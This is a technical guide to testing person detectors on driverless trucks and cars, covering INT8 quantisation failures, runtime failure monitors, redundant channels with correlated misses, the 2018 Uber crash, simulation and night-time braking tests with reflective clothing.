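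Converting a detector to INT8 can stop it from detecting anything. On the Raspberry Pi, the fully quantised model ran 2.4 times as fast as the FP32 version but detected nothing in any image. The NMS-free branch puts box positions from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1 into one table, and the conversion used a single step size for the whole table. To reach 640 with 255 steps, each step must be at least 2.5, so a score of 0.85 rounds to zero. Keeping the output layers in FP32 restored the detections, but the model then ran only 1.37 times as fast as the FP32 version. An INT8 version of YOLOv8n in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) also detected nothing, and was slower than the original. Its class scores were all zero too, though the paper did not establish why.

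Other detectors still work in INT8, but the loss of accuracy varies. Sapkota and Karkee say that YOLO26 keeps nearly the same mAP. On phones, *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) measured an average loss of 6.5 mAP points for YOLOv8, but at most 0.1 with a different conversion method. Shin found that INT8 cut the mAP of DETR, a transformer detector, from 0.42 to 0.24. Its mAP for small objects fell by 77 to 85 percent, which would matter most for detecting distant people. When Shin quantised mainly the first half of DETR, one manufacturer's tool caused no loss, while another tool reduced mAP by 37 percent.

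The same INT8 file can also behave differently on different chips. Shin ran one image classifier on several processors and compared its answers on 1,000 images. In FP32, all the processors gave the same answers. In INT8, processors that used different routines for the integer arithmetic disagreed on 35 to 42 images, although overall accuracy hardly changed. INT8 made the classifier about twice as fast on some processors and 1.7 times slower on others. On a Qualcomm chip, which ignored the file's scaling values, accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 percent without an error message.

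The way a file specifies its quantisation can affect detection time. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) found that, on a Jetson AGX Orin, INT8 shortened detection time with only one of two ways of building the same detectors in Nvidia's TensorRT software.

The final test must use the exported file that the team will ship, on the intended processor, with the same software versions and power setting. The team should choose the confidence threshold after export, because conversion can shift the scores. It should also run the original and exported detectors on the same validation images and list every person whom only one of them detects. If the exported version misses six crouching workers that the original detected, but detects six standing workers that the original missed, recall stays the same even though the truck is now more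 dangerous to anyone who crouches.

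## Testing monitors and second detectors that catch misses

Even a well-tested detector will miss some people, so a team can add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the detector's output can be trusted, or a second detector that looks for the same people. Either helps only if it works on the images where the first detector fails, so the evaluator has to test the combination on those images.

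### Two kinds of runtime monitor

One kind of monitor compares each image with the training data and raises an alert if the difference is too large. SMIRK, a research system for emergency braking, has such a monitor. The other kind checks the detector's output or internal activity for signs that the detector has missed someone.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can raise needless alerts and overlook the detector's misses. For example, a detector trained without images of snow may still find everyone in a snow-covered yard, then miss a crouching worker in an ordinary aisle. The monitor would raise an alert in the yard but not in the aisle.

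*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a small YOLOv5 model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first looked for unfamiliar images, and rejected any whose brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The second, a failure predictor, stored the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections and rejected results outside that range. The third checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach path. The table gives shares of all 2,212 test images, and an error is a missed runway or a false box.

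| Monitor | Errors it rejected | Errors it let through | Correct results it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Approach path | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Failure predictor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught 48 percent of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. On its own, the monitor for unfamiliar images was barely better than chance, rejecting 19 percent of images and catching 20 percent of errors. The failure predictor did about twice as well as chance.

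When images were artificially altered with moderate defocus blur, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected all of them, blocking every correct result along with the errors. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the monitor caught only 16 percent of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

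### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

A stronger failure predictor comes from Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without human labels. For each image, the monitor works in four steps:

1. It takes the feature maps from the three grids of YOLOv8l, a large YOLOv8 model.
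2. DINO processes the same image and summarises it in 768 numbers.
3. A small trained network combines the three feature maps with DINO's summary, and produces one list of 64 numbers for the detector and another for DINO.
4. The monitor treats the lists *a* and *b* as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|). The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Below 0.843, the monitor rejects the image.

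The researchers trained the monitor on COCO photographs of people. They labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8l missed anyone in it, with the confidence and IoU thresholds both set to 0.5. Training reduces the angle between the two 64-number vectors for safe images and increases it for unsafe ones. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are usually close to perpendicular, so an image that neither model can represent meaningfully should trigger an alert by default.

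Zimmermann and colleagues set the cosine threshold so that the monitor would reject 5 percent of safe images in the validation data. They then tested it on 2,693 photographs of 10,777 people. YOLOv8l found 64.3 percent of the people in all the photographs and 84.5 percent of those in the photographs the monitor accepted.

Methods that flag unfamiliar images raised recall to at most 65.5 percent, though their task was harder because they learned only from safe images. A network trained on the same safe and unsafe labels but given only DINO's summary reached 69.1 percent. When the researchers kept both models but replaced the angle with an ordinary output layer, recall was 83.7 percent, so most of the gain comes from combining the two models.

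The gain shrinks when conditions change. The researchers kept the same threshold for COCO-O, the collection of weather photographs and artwork.

| Images | Recall on all images | Recall on accepted images | Best method for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| COCO-O, bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| COCO-O, sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| COCO-O, average of six groups | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

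In bad weather, the detector still missed 29 percent of the people in accepted images, a recall of 71 percent. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, which gives a recall of 85 percent for new conditions too.

### Why recall on accepted images can mislead

Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images the monitor rejected, but their figures imply that those images contained at least 24 percent of the people. The detector found 64.3 percent of all 10,777 people, or about 6,930. Its recall on accepted images was 84.5 percent, so even if all 6,930 were in accepted images, those images contained at most about 8,200 people (6,930 ÷ 0.845). The real share in rejected images is probably higher, because the detector must have found some people there too. If it found 40 percent of them, the rejected images contained 45 percent of all the people.

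The alerts also had a real benefit. By the same figures, the detector missed about 3,850 people, and at most 1,270 of them were in accepted images, so at least two thirds were in images that triggered an alert.

Recall on accepted images hides the cost of rejecting images. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 encounters, and a team compares two monitors.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
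| Encounters rejected | 60 | 600 |
| Misses caught | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Needless alerts | 30 | 555 |
| Recall on accepted encounters | 97.9% | 98.8% |

Monitor B has the higher recall, but it raises an alert for more than half of the people the detector already found. A monitor that accepted a single easy encounter would have 100 percent recall.

Every photograph in the COCO test contained at least one person, so the test does not show how often the monitor would raise an alert in an empty aisle, where a truck may spend most of its time. If the monitor rejected 5 percent of images there too, a camera taking 30 images per second would produce 1.5 false alerts per second on average. The study also omits the simple alternative of setting the confidence threshold below 0.5, which would have raised the detector's recall without any monitor. A team should compare the two options at the same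 number of needless stops.

### How to score a monitor

The evaluator should count how many of the encounters the detector missed led the monitor or second detector to raise an alert early enough for the machine to react. An alert on one frame out of 30 may be enough, or it may come too late.

A monitor is harder to test when the detector rarely misses, because the team can measure how often the monitor catches misses only when misses occur. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the monitor catches at least 90 percent of misses, the team needs 29 misses, all of them caught. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000, collecting 29 misses would take about 29,000 encounters. Staging difficult encounters yields misses faster, but the team should report the results separately for each condition, because a monitor that catches every miss in dim light may catch none of the misses involving crouching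 workers.

Needless alerts rise steeply as a monitor catches more misses. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that summarises a laser-based detector's internal activity over four successive scans, covering 1.5 seconds. In 918 of 6,019 test scans, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car.

| Scans with a miss that the monitor caught | False alerts among the other scans |
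|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the last setting, the monitor would raise an alert on 79 percent of all scans. A version that used one scan at a time had false alerts on 82 percent, so using several scans helped a little. Yatbaz and colleagues also tried the detector's highest confidence score as a warning sign, and it did worse than chance. They suggest that scans with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a high score. They present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

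To estimate how many needless stops the monitor's alerts would cause, the team has to run the monitor on continuous video from ordinary shifts and apply the machine's actual stopping rule.

The monitor's delay also has to fit within the total delay the machine can tolerate. The part of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor that compares scans takes only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction has to run DINO as well as the detector, and its developers have not measured how long that takes. They suggest checking only some of the images. If the monitor checks every tenth image at 30 images per second, a truck moving at 3 metres per second travels a metre between checks.

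### What the machine does after an alert

An alert protects people only if the machine reacts to it safely, by stopping, slowing down or handing control to a person. Each reaction needs enough time and distance, so the team should test the alert and the reaction together. A truck that slows to walking pace at each alert may keep working despite frequent false alerts, but only if tests show that it can still stop for a person whom the detector finds late.

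Rejecting a detection can be dangerous, because the detection may be correct. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) describes a checker for signals that YOLOv8 finds in a railway yard. The checker uses conventional image processing to search each box for two half-circles at the expected angle, and rejects the detection if it does not find them. On generated images, it cut the smallest model's false detections from 4,597 to 2, and each check took 0.7 milliseconds. It also rejected correct detections, so recall fell from 58 to 50 percent. The checker cannot catch a missed signal, because it examines only the boxes the detector outputs.

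Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) then put the checker into a simulated train and ran each configuration 500 times in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*. Without any safeguard, the train stopped at a phantom stop signal in every run, so it was always safe but never reached its destination. With a map of the signals and a rule that the train must stop if it detects no signal where the map shows one, 82.8 percent of runs were free of dangerous situations. Adding the checker reduced that share to 63.0 percent. In some runs, a signal changed from "go" to "stop", the checker wrongly rejected the detection of the stop signal, and the train drove past it.

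A monitor for missed people should therefore be able to trigger a stop but never cancel one. If the detector reports a person, the machine should brake without waiting for the monitor.

### What a second detector adds

Safety engineers call each independent path from sensor to output a channel. Suppose a truck has two channels and stops if either detects a person. Each channel misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person in 1 of every 1 million encounters (0.001 × 0.001).

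Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun. Then

joint miss rate = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.000051,

or about 5 in 100,000. The shared causes make the joint rate about 50 times higher, and they account for 98 percent of it. Halving the independent misses of both channels would barely change the result.

A second channel also adds false stops. If each channel causes four per shift, at different moments, the truck stops needlessly eight times. Requiring both channels to agree would prevent most of these stops, but a miss by either channel could then cause a collision, and the miss rate would rise to almost 2 in 1,000.

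### The risk assessment for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated whether cameras alone could protect an unstaffed freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. They allowed the system to miss an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours, the limit for SIL 3, partly because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

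The design has six channels in three modules. Each module has one channel with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. A final voter compares the three modules' outputs, and the train brakes as soon as they disagree. The train therefore hits an obstacle only if all three modules miss it, or if a voter or other hardware fails. These hardware failures contribute little to the risk.

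The first test looks for types of obstacle that a channel systematically misses. The team divides the images that the network classifies as obstacles into groups, such that the network's output stays the same as one image in a group gradually changes into another. It then draws random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after the number of packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons. With *n* equally common groups, the average number of draws is

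*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*),

or about 29 for ten groups. Rare groups take longer. The team repeats the process to find how many draws nearly always complete the set. It then supposes that there is one more group, which the network misses, and calculates how many further draws would almost certainly include it. If none of these draws produces a miss, the team concludes that no such group exists.

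That conclusion holds only for groups above a chosen frequency. By the rule of three, the team needs about 30,000 random images to have a 95 percent chance of drawing a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 obstacles. The test also cannot reveal an obstacle that is missing from the database.

The second test checks whether the two channels' misses are independent. For each image, a program marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's result. The team then uses a chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical link, to compare the two channels' marks. If the test finds a link, the team retrains the network or changes its structure. Otherwise, the team treats the misses as independent.

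This is weak evidence of independence. A test that finds no link may have used too few images to detect one. More importantly, two channels can rely on different pixels when they succeed and still both miss a grey object against grey ballast. Counting the objects that both channels miss would test independence directly.

Gleirscher and colleagues then calculated the failure rate. They assumed that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, a figure they based on published reports and not on their own tests. If the channels are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. They also assumed that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours. The result is

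(2 ÷ 24) × 0.0016³ = 0.00000000034 per hour,

or 3.4 failures in 10 billion hours, almost 300 times better than the limit. For a single module, the same inputs give 1.3 failures in 10,000 hours. The paper prints 6 in 100,000, but this slip does not affect the final result.

The large margin depends almost entirely on the three modules missing obstacles independently. With two demands a day, the limit allows the system to miss 1.2 of every 1 million obstacles. The system reaches that limit if the other two modules both miss just 0.075 percent of the obstacles that one module misses. At 5 percent, the system fails 6.7 times in 1 million hours, which is 67 times the limit.

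Gleirscher and colleagues expect the modules to be independent because they would have different training and different software, and because the cameras should detect fog or a sandstorm and stop the train. But the calculation assumes this independence, and the second test covers only the two channels within a module. All six channels use cameras, so they could all miss a dark object at night without any sign of a camera fault. The assessment does not estimate how often six channels would stop the train needlessly.

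### Do different networks miss the same objects?

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured how often pairs of small neural networks misclassified the same images of handwritten letters and everyday objects. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the objects, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Changing a network's architecture or its starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the objects.

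For two channels with the same small miss rate *p*, the researchers give the approximation

joint miss rate ≈ correlation × *p* + *p*².

If two channels each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same person in 6 cases out of 10,000. The second channel therefore catches only 40 percent of the first one's misses, whereas an independent channel would catch 99.9 percent. The networks studied were simple classifiers, so the exact correlations may not apply to detectors.

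In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They counted the objects on which every detector in a group made an error, either a miss or a false alarm.

| Detectors | Objects on which all of them were wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLO11n | 14.5% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% |
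| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% |
| YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLO11n | 13.1% |
| YOLOv8n, RT-DETR and FCOS | 5.7% |

If two detectors were each wrong on 19.4 percent of objects and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.8 percent. When the second detector was another YOLO model, both were wrong on almost four times that share. Adding FCOS, an older one-stage detector with a different design, worked much better, although some errors still overlapped. Even the three most varied detectors in the table shared more than a quarter of YOLOv8n's errors, whereas the freight-train calculation requires the shared portion to be less than a thousandth.

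Nagao and Machida also tested YOLOv8n with extra cameras mounted 30 to 60 centimetres to either side of the first. With five cameras, the detector got 9.7 percent of objects wrong in every view, about the same as with one camera and two different detectors. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the extra cameras, because the researchers scored them on the objects visible from the centre. A second detector with a different design may still be the cheaper improvement for a team that already has one camera. All the images came from one simulated town, so the team would need to repeat the measurement on its own site.

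### Camera and radar

Adding a different type of sensor removes some shared causes of misses that a second network cannot. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. But according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently can be wrong when a fault occurs before the software combines their data. A frozen or delayed image no longer matches the radar's measurements. A calibration error shifts objects to the wrong place while each sensor appears to work normally.

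The sensors also provide different information. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. A radar may confirm that something is ahead without showing whether it is a person or a pallet. If the machine stops only for people, the radar cannot make up for a camera that misses a person. Adding radar also doesn't help when a rack hides a worker from both sensors.

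The team can list the triggering conditions from the hazard analysis and mark which channels still work in each. Any condition that disables every channel needs another remedy, such as a lower speed or a narrower ODD. The team should also cause shared faults on purpose and check that the machine stops. For example, they can freeze the images, delay one sensor's data or turn its mount by a few degrees.

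### Measuring joint misses

To measure the overlap, the team records every channel during the same encounters and counts the people that all of them miss. Suppose two channels each miss 30 people in 3,000 encounters, a rate of 1 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in 0.3 encounters on average. If both miss the same person in six encounters, the joint miss rate is 0.2 percent, 20 times the rate expected under independence, and its 95 percent upper bound is 0.4 percent. The team should use that upper bound in its calculations.

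A stricter limit on joint misses takes more data to verify. To show that two channels together miss at most 1 person in 1 million, a team would need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data, so testing for independence instead would not avoid the large test. Staged encounters in dim light, rain and crowded aisles can reveal a shared weakness much sooner. One joint miss in a few hundred of them is enough to show that the two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied under those conditions.

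## Testing the whole machine in simulation and on site

Detectors, monitors and backup sensors only supply information. Stopping the machine in time also depends on the tracker, the decision software, the brakes and sometimes a driver, so the team has to test all of these parts together. It can start in a simulator, where collisions are harmless, then move to a test track and finally to the site.

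### Why good detections may not prevent a collision

A detector's score can make the machine look less safe or safer than it is. If the tracker keeps a worker's position for half a second after the last detection, a few missed frames do no harm. But a machine can hit a worker even if the detector finds the worker in every image. The warehouse truck in the delay budget needs 4.65 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, so if a worker steps out from behind a rack 4 metres ahead and stands still, the truck hits the worker at 1.6 metres per second. The software can also ignore a correct detection, for example because it predicts that the person will stay out of the machine's path.

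### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did and found that the car, which used lidar, radar and cameras, detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
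|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

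Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path, so its predictions did not reflect her steady movement across the road. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

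The car had enough room to stop. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within both limits, stopping from 71 km/h takes about 41 metres. The car was about 108 metres away when it first detected the woman. It was still about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact, and a correct prediction then would have been just early enough for it to stop.

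The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The car's original emergency braking system, made by Volvo, was switched off, so it could not act as a backup. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both systems.

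Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, so even many uneventful trips are weak evidence of how a car will handle a rare situation. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the impact.

A frame-by-frame test would have given this system a high score if it accepted any class and zero if it required "pedestrian". Neither version would have revealed that the tracker lost the object's history when its class changed. To find such a fault, the team has to give the tracker a crossing object whose class keeps changing and check whether the predicted path continues across the road.

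### Closed-loop simulation

A recorded video stays the same whatever the machine decides. In a closed-loop simulation, each decision affects the next image:

1. The simulator draws what the camera would see from the truck's current position.
2. The detector, tracker and decision software process the image.
3. After the delay measured on the real hardware, the simulator applies any brake command to a model of the truck.
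4. It moves the truck and the people forward by a fraction of a second and draws the next image.

The run ends when the truck stops, passes the person or hits them. The team records the smallest gap between the truck and the person, and the speed of any impact. The team also has to add the software's processing delay deliberately, because a simulator may pause while the software calculates.

Volvo used simulation to estimate how its own system would have responded in Tempe, testing 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the simulated car avoided her because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. A replay of the original recording could not have shown the effect of braking, because the recorded car did not brake.

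### Covering arrays and scenario search

Even a fast simulator cannot run every combination of conditions. Four factors with three levels each give 81 combinations, and ten such factors give 59,049. A covering array is a smaller set that contains every pair of levels at least once. For four factors, nine scenarios are enough:

| Scenario | Light | Worker's posture | Worker comes from | Truck speed |
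|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Standing | Ahead | 1 m/s |
| 2 | Bright | Crouching | The left | 2 m/s |
| 3 | Bright | Carrying a box | Behind a rack | 3 m/s |
| 4 | Dim | Standing | The left | 3 m/s |
| 5 | Dim | Crouching | Behind a rack | 1 m/s |
| 6 | Dim | Carrying a box | Ahead | 2 m/s |
| 7 | Low sun | Standing | Behind a rack | 2 m/s |
| 8 | Low sun | Crouching | Ahead | 3 m/s |
| 9 | Low sun | Carrying a box | The left | 1 m/s |

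If the truck always fails when a worker crouches in low sun, scenario 8 will reveal it. The array can miss a failure that requires three conditions, such as a crouching worker, dim light and a speed of 3 metres per second, because it contains only a third of all such combinations. Covering all of them takes 27 scenarios.

A search program can find failures between the chosen levels. It runs some scenarios, picks those with the smallest gap between truck and worker, changes them slightly and runs them again. Suppose the truck stops 1.2 metres short of a worker who steps out 6 metres ahead. The program might try a faster walk, then dimmer light, keeping each change that shrinks the gap, until the truck hits the worker.

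Some of these collisions will be unavoidable, for example if the worker appears half a metre in front of the truck. The team can identify them by repeating the run with a perfect detector. If the truck still hits the worker, the remedy is a lower speed or a barrier. A search also can't provide a failure rate, because it deliberately targets scenarios likely to end in a collision. If 50 of its 500 scenarios do, that doesn't mean 10% of situations on site would. To estimate a rate, the team has to sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on site.

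### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes a scenario in a way that should not affect the result, then compares the two results. It needs no labels, so the team can run it on large numbers of recordings and simulations.

| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Mirror the image | The boxes move to the mirrored positions |
| Give the worker a different jacket | The truck stops at about the same place |
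| Add a second worker further away | The truck stops no later than before |
| Switch the object's class between "vehicle" and "bicycle" | The predicted path continues in the same direction |

The last test targets the fault in Uber's software. Small differences are normal, so the team has to set a tolerance for each test, such as 20 centimetres for the stopping position.

A metamorphic test reveals only inconsistency, so a detector passes even if it misses a crouching worker in both the original and the mirrored image. The team also has to check that the change should make no difference. A dark jacket against a dark wall is harder to see, so if the machine stops later there, that is a weakness but not necessarily a software fault.

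### What simulators leave out

Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a woman who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. It tested when the system would brake, but not whether the real sensors would have recognised her at night. The simulated car also slowed from about 70 km/h to less than 16 km/h, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's statement that the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 45 km/h for a pedestrian and 48 km/h for a cyclist.

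A simulator can reveal a problem only if it reproduces the cause. If it draws reflective strips as ordinary grey cloth, it will not show how they look to a camera in the glare of headlights. Similarly, if it ignores how a wet floor or a heavy load affects braking, it will not show the extra distance the truck needs to stop.

Before relying on a simulator, the team should recreate some physical trials in it and check whether the truck first detects the person and stops at the same distances as in the real trials. Suppose the simulated truck detects a crouching worker from 9 metres away and the real truck does so from 6. The simulator then overstates how well the truck detects crouching workers, even if both trucks stopped in time.

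### Track tests by day and at night

In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu analysed track tests of 11 cars from the 2020 model year. Each car approached a mannequin at 40 km/h. The mannequin crossed the road at a walk or a run, stood facing away from the car, or walked away from it. Hsu counted how often the collision warning sounded, not whether the car braked.

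For all 11 cars combined, the warning failed in 8 percent of 190 runs by day, 33 percent of 152 runs at night with low beams, and 17 percent of 191 runs at night with high beams. Results differed widely between cars. The table shows how often five of the cars gave a warning.

| Car | Day, crossing | Day, not crossing | Night with low beams, crossing | Night with low beams, not crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
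| 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| 7 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian, even in daylight. Car 7 always did, but in daylight it usually failed to warn of a pedestrian who was not crossing. A test with only one kind of movement would have passed one of these cars and failed the other.

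Hsu used a statistical test to check whether each car treated crossing and non-crossing pedestrians differently. At night with low beams, the test flagged only car 5. Car 8 counted as consistent because it never gave a warning, so consistency is only useful alongside the failure rate.

Some warnings also came too late. With low beams, car 11 warned of a crossing pedestrian in three of six runs, on average 0.18 seconds before the collision for the walking mannequin and 0.06 seconds for the running one. At 40 km/h, the car was then at most 2 metres away, and it needs more than 6 metres to stop even under full braking. A whole-machine test should count these runs as failures.

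Cars may also handle a standard scenario better than a variation on it. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes how the motorists' association AAA tested four 2026 cars. All four avoided collisions in standard intersection scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. The tests involved vehicles, not pedestrians, but they are a good reason to vary any published test procedure.

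### Workers in reflective clothing

Reflective clothing can make automatic braking worse at night, even though it helps drivers see people. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

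The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A figure of 100 percent means the car stopped in time.

| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
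| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 percent, but the Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break up the human shape that the systems are designed to recognize.

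The 167 runs covered 26 conditions and three cars, an average of about two runs per car in each condition, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The result for the strips is stronger because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them under any lighting. But road workers wear such strips on bright fluorescent cloth, a combination Kidd and Spivey did not test.

AAA tested cars' automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on a track in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (AAA, 2025). It dressed a dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips, as worn by American road workers. A robotic platform moved the dummy across the track at 5 km/h while the car approached at 40 km/h. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strayed more than 10 centimetres from its path. It completed at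 least five valid runs per condition.

At night, a 2024 Honda Accord braked for the dummy in ordinary clothes in three of five runs and avoided it in two. When the dummy wore worker's clothing, the car gave no warning, did not brake and hit it at full speed in all five runs. By day, the Accord avoided the dummy every time in either outfit. A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, day and night.

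Five runs are enough to show a serious problem with the Accord. If it hits the dummy in all five, the true collision rate in that condition is at least 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The runs are weaker evidence that the clothing caused the collisions. If clothing made no difference, all three runs in which the car braked would fall in the ordinary-clothing group by chance about one time in 12.

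A collision count also doesn't show how narrowly a car avoided hitting the dummy. With the dummy in ordinary clothes at night, the Camry always stayed at least 1.4 metres away. A Tesla Model 3 avoided four collisions out of five, but by only 26 to 46 centimetres. Slightly worn brakes or a damp road could have turned those near misses into collisions.

The problem persists in newer cars. In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of six current models. All six stopped for an adult in an ordinary safety vest, as Hesse (2026) reports in *ADAC-Studie*. But according to ADAC's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), systems failed with reflective work clothing and children's clothing. WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) reports that they often recognised people in highly reflective clothing too late. Passing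 a test with a vest is therefore weak evidence that a car will stop for someone in a full set of work clothes.

Accident records show the same weakness in darkness as the track tests. IIHS found that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. Work vehicles may do worse than cars. In *Cargo vans and work pickups struggle in IIHS crash avoidance tests* (IIHS, 2026), the first commercial vehicles tested often received marginal or poor ratings. But two electric delivery vans earned the top rating for avoiding pedestrians, so better performance is feasible.

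Certain printed patterns on clothing or signs can also hide a person from a detector. Researchers have designed such patterns, but ordinary workwear is the more common risk on most sites, so the team should test the detector with the clothes people wear there.

### A trial on an industrial site

Car tests seldom include people who crouch, kneel or reach into a rack. A team with a driverless warehouse truck could run its own trial with soft dummies:

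| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Posture | Standing, walking, crouching, bending, lying, carrying a box |
| Direction | From ahead, from the left, from the right, from behind a rack |
| Light | Normal lamps, dimmest permitted light |

These factors give 48 combinations. Running each one seven times makes 336 runs, which take about 17 hours at three minutes per run. A moving platform can carry the walking dummy, and the other dummies can slide into place.

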